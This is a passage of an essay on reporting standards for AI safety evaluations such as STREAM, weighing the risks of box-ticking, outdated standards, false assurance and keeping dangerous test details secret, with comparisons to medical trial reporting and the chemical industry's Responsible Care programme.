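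Experienced staff should help too, since the sponsors that had registered the most trials were much better than the smallest ones at posting results on time. But McCaslin and colleagues point out that AI companies produce their reports on tight commercial schedules, with contributions from several internal teams and outside evaluators. Even a developer with plenty of capable staff can give them too little time. McCaslin and colleagues hope that STREAM's three-page template will make the work faster.

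Software could take over part of the work. Testing tools can already record most settings automatically, and a program can check whether a report states the number of runs. Software will be less useful for items that call for judgment, such as whether a description of elicitation is detailed enough. Reed and colleagues found some subjective judgment unavoidable, even though they had a detailed scoring guide and had all helped to write the standard. They settled most disagreements by discussion and a few by majority vote.

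### Standards that go out of date

CONSORT took decades to spread, and an AI standard may not have that long. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) argues that standards for testing general-purpose AI are insufficient and "potentially even harmful" if they can't adapt. Models gain abilities abruptly, test questions leak into training data, and a rigid standard could hold back better methods. The paper proposes a permanent group of independent researchers within the EU's institutions to keep the standards current.

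The objection is much stronger for standards that prescribe methods than for those that govern reporting. A rule that every developer must run a particular hacking test could become useless once most models pass it. But readers of test results will always want to know the model version, the number of attempts and the grader. CONSORT-AI's guidance on handling input data has aged badly, but its item on the software version is as relevant to chatbots as it was to medical imaging. A sensible standard could keep a stable core of such items and revise the rest more often.

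Frequent revision means that developers and checkers must keep learning new rules, and it makes scores from different years hard to compare. The people in charge of a standard would also need to know which items aren't working. Julia Lane, who wrote a report on AI standards for NIST, notes that organisations often develop them without a formal way to measure adoption or effects. "If you just ask for standards, you're going to get a lot of standards," she said in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards*, but added that people may not adopt them.

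### Will companies just tick the boxes?

If a gatekeeper makes a checklist compulsory, companies may learn to satisfy it without becoming any more informative. Responsible Care, which required members to make their environmental and safety policies public, is a rough example. According to Li and colleagues, a campaign group telephoned 192 of the members' facilities in 1992 to ask nine questions about those policies. Of these, 58% responded, and 17% of those, or about 19 facilities, answered all nine questions. The association introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996, but when the campaigners repeated the exercise two years later, only a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to share the required information.

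McCaslin and colleagues tried to make STREAM hard to satisfy this way. They avoided vague questions, such as whether a report describes how the developer built the test, because almost any sentence would count as an answer. Their scoring guide requires specific facts, such as the question-writers' experience in the field and whether somebody independent reviewed the answer key. A company can still answer evasively, but a checker can more easily see that a fact is missing.

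A false answer is also riskier when it is specific. If a developer states that it ran a test ten times and its logs show two runs, an employee or an investigator can prove the statement false.

Ticking boxes could still do harm by taking time away from better work. Staff with three days to finish a report might spend them on wording when they should be investigating a strange result. The journal trials did not measure this harm, so it would be wrong to assume there is none. This risk is a good reason to enforce a short list of important items.

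### Does fuller reporting lead to better tests?

There is little evidence that the record from science predicts what AI companies will do. Most studies of reporting guidelines measure what a paper contains, and a researcher can report a bad study fully and accurately.

The best evidence concerns the sharing of data and code. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) cites research showing that journals that require data sharing publish more reproducible results. It also cites a finding that about a quarter of articles in fields that require data and code sharing contain non-trivial coding errors, which outsiders can find and correct if they can see the code. But careful researchers may prefer the stricter journals, which would explain part of the first result. Even a badly designed study can also be reproducible, because other people only need to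 get the same numbers from the same data.

The evidence that reporting rules change study design is even weaker. The checklist at *PLOS ONE* led authors to describe their animals' housing but not to report more of the main safeguards against bias. Reports of those safeguards became more common at *Nature*, but some authors may have been mentioning precautions they had always taken.

AI developers could do better here because they run similar tests on one model after another. A medical researcher who forgot to calculate a sample size can't fix that once the trial is over, but a developer that has to admit it had no human experts to compare with its model can recruit some before the next release. Under STREAM, developers also report whether they decided what a score would mean before or after running the test, so a company that wants to give the better answer has to decide beforehand. Nobody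 has yet measured whether companies respond like this, but it is probably the main way a reporting standard could improve the tests themselves.

### The danger of false assurance

Critics of early standards worry that a weak test with an official-looking label will persuade people that a model is safe. King and Lenox describe a similar danger in industry programmes, calling it a "smoke screen". Outsiders can learn something from the differences when companies respond to public pressure in their own ways, but once they all join the same programme, the good and bad ones look alike. After an accident, a company can also point to its membership as a sign that it wasn't negligent.

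An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that half of all developers test carefully, and that 80% of the careful ones and 20% of the careless ones publish a detailed report. A reader who sees a detailed report can be 80% confident that the developer is careful. If a standard leads every developer to publish a report that looks detailed, that confidence should fall to 50%. Readers who don't notice the change will trust too many developers.

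Good reporting would not prevent every misunderstanding of this kind. Paskov and colleagues give the example of Llama 3, a model whose weights Meta released. Meta tested how often the model complied with harmful requests, but not what happened after someone removed its safeguards, which users can do cheaply by training it further. Even from a complete and honest report of Meta's test, readers would have learned little about the danger from a modified version.

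McCaslin and colleagues' standard covers only reporting, and they warn against using it directly to judge whether a model is safe. People may do so anyway, especially if they see a single percentage without the explanation behind it.

But companies can hide poor performance behind a standard only while outsiders can't judge that performance for themselves, and a reporting standard gives outsiders the information to do so. Responsible Care offered the public a label and very little data. A separate law had forced factories to publish their emissions, which let King and Lenox show that the program wasn't working. In this respect, STREAM is more like that law than like Responsible Care. As a small example, OpenAI's report on o3 disclosed the answer format of the virology test, so readers could later work out why the test had failed to separate o3 from its predecessor.

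The risk of false assurance is a stronger argument against certificates and seals of approval than against reporting standards. But publishing a weakness protects people only if someone competent reads the report and others hear what they found. Few people read the methods section of a model report, and many more see the headline score.

### Details that are too dangerous to publish

Some details of AI tests should stay secret because they would help an attacker, such as instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous or a list of the tricks that got past a model's safeguards. Medical trials rarely raise this problem, so the record from journals offers little guidance on solving it.

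Often the developer can black out part of the text, such as the name of a pathogen in a sample question. When the developer can't publish a detail even with redactions, STREAM relies on attestation by a third party. The developer shows the information to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, then states in its report exactly what it shared and includes the body's statement about the information. Scorers can then treat the item as satisfied.

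This is a good answer to the claim that danger justifies telling nobody. It also means that companies don't lose points for being responsible.

Attestation still leaves the developer with a lot of control. McCaslin and colleagues flag some items that are likely to require secrecy, but they let developers use attestation wherever they reasonably believe that publishing a detail would not be in the public interest. A company could stretch that to cover details that are merely embarrassing. It can also choose a sympathetic third party. Responsible Care's peer reviewers came from the industry they were reviewing, and they did little to make member companies more open.

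The developer writes the report, so it could also leave out an unfavourable statement from a third party and accept a slightly lower score. Embedded evaluators are in a stronger position because they can publish their own findings, subject to redactions. Even a favourable statement may mean less than readers think, because a third party could truthfully confirm that it had received a full description of a test without saying whether the test was any good.

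Attestation also loses much of the benefit of openness, because far fewer people can look for mistakes. Suppose 20 outside experts read a report independently, and each has a 10% chance of noticing a serious flaw in a test. The chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If only one reviewer sees the crucial detail, that reviewer would have to be almost nine times as likely as a typical outside expert to spot the flaw to protect the public equally well.
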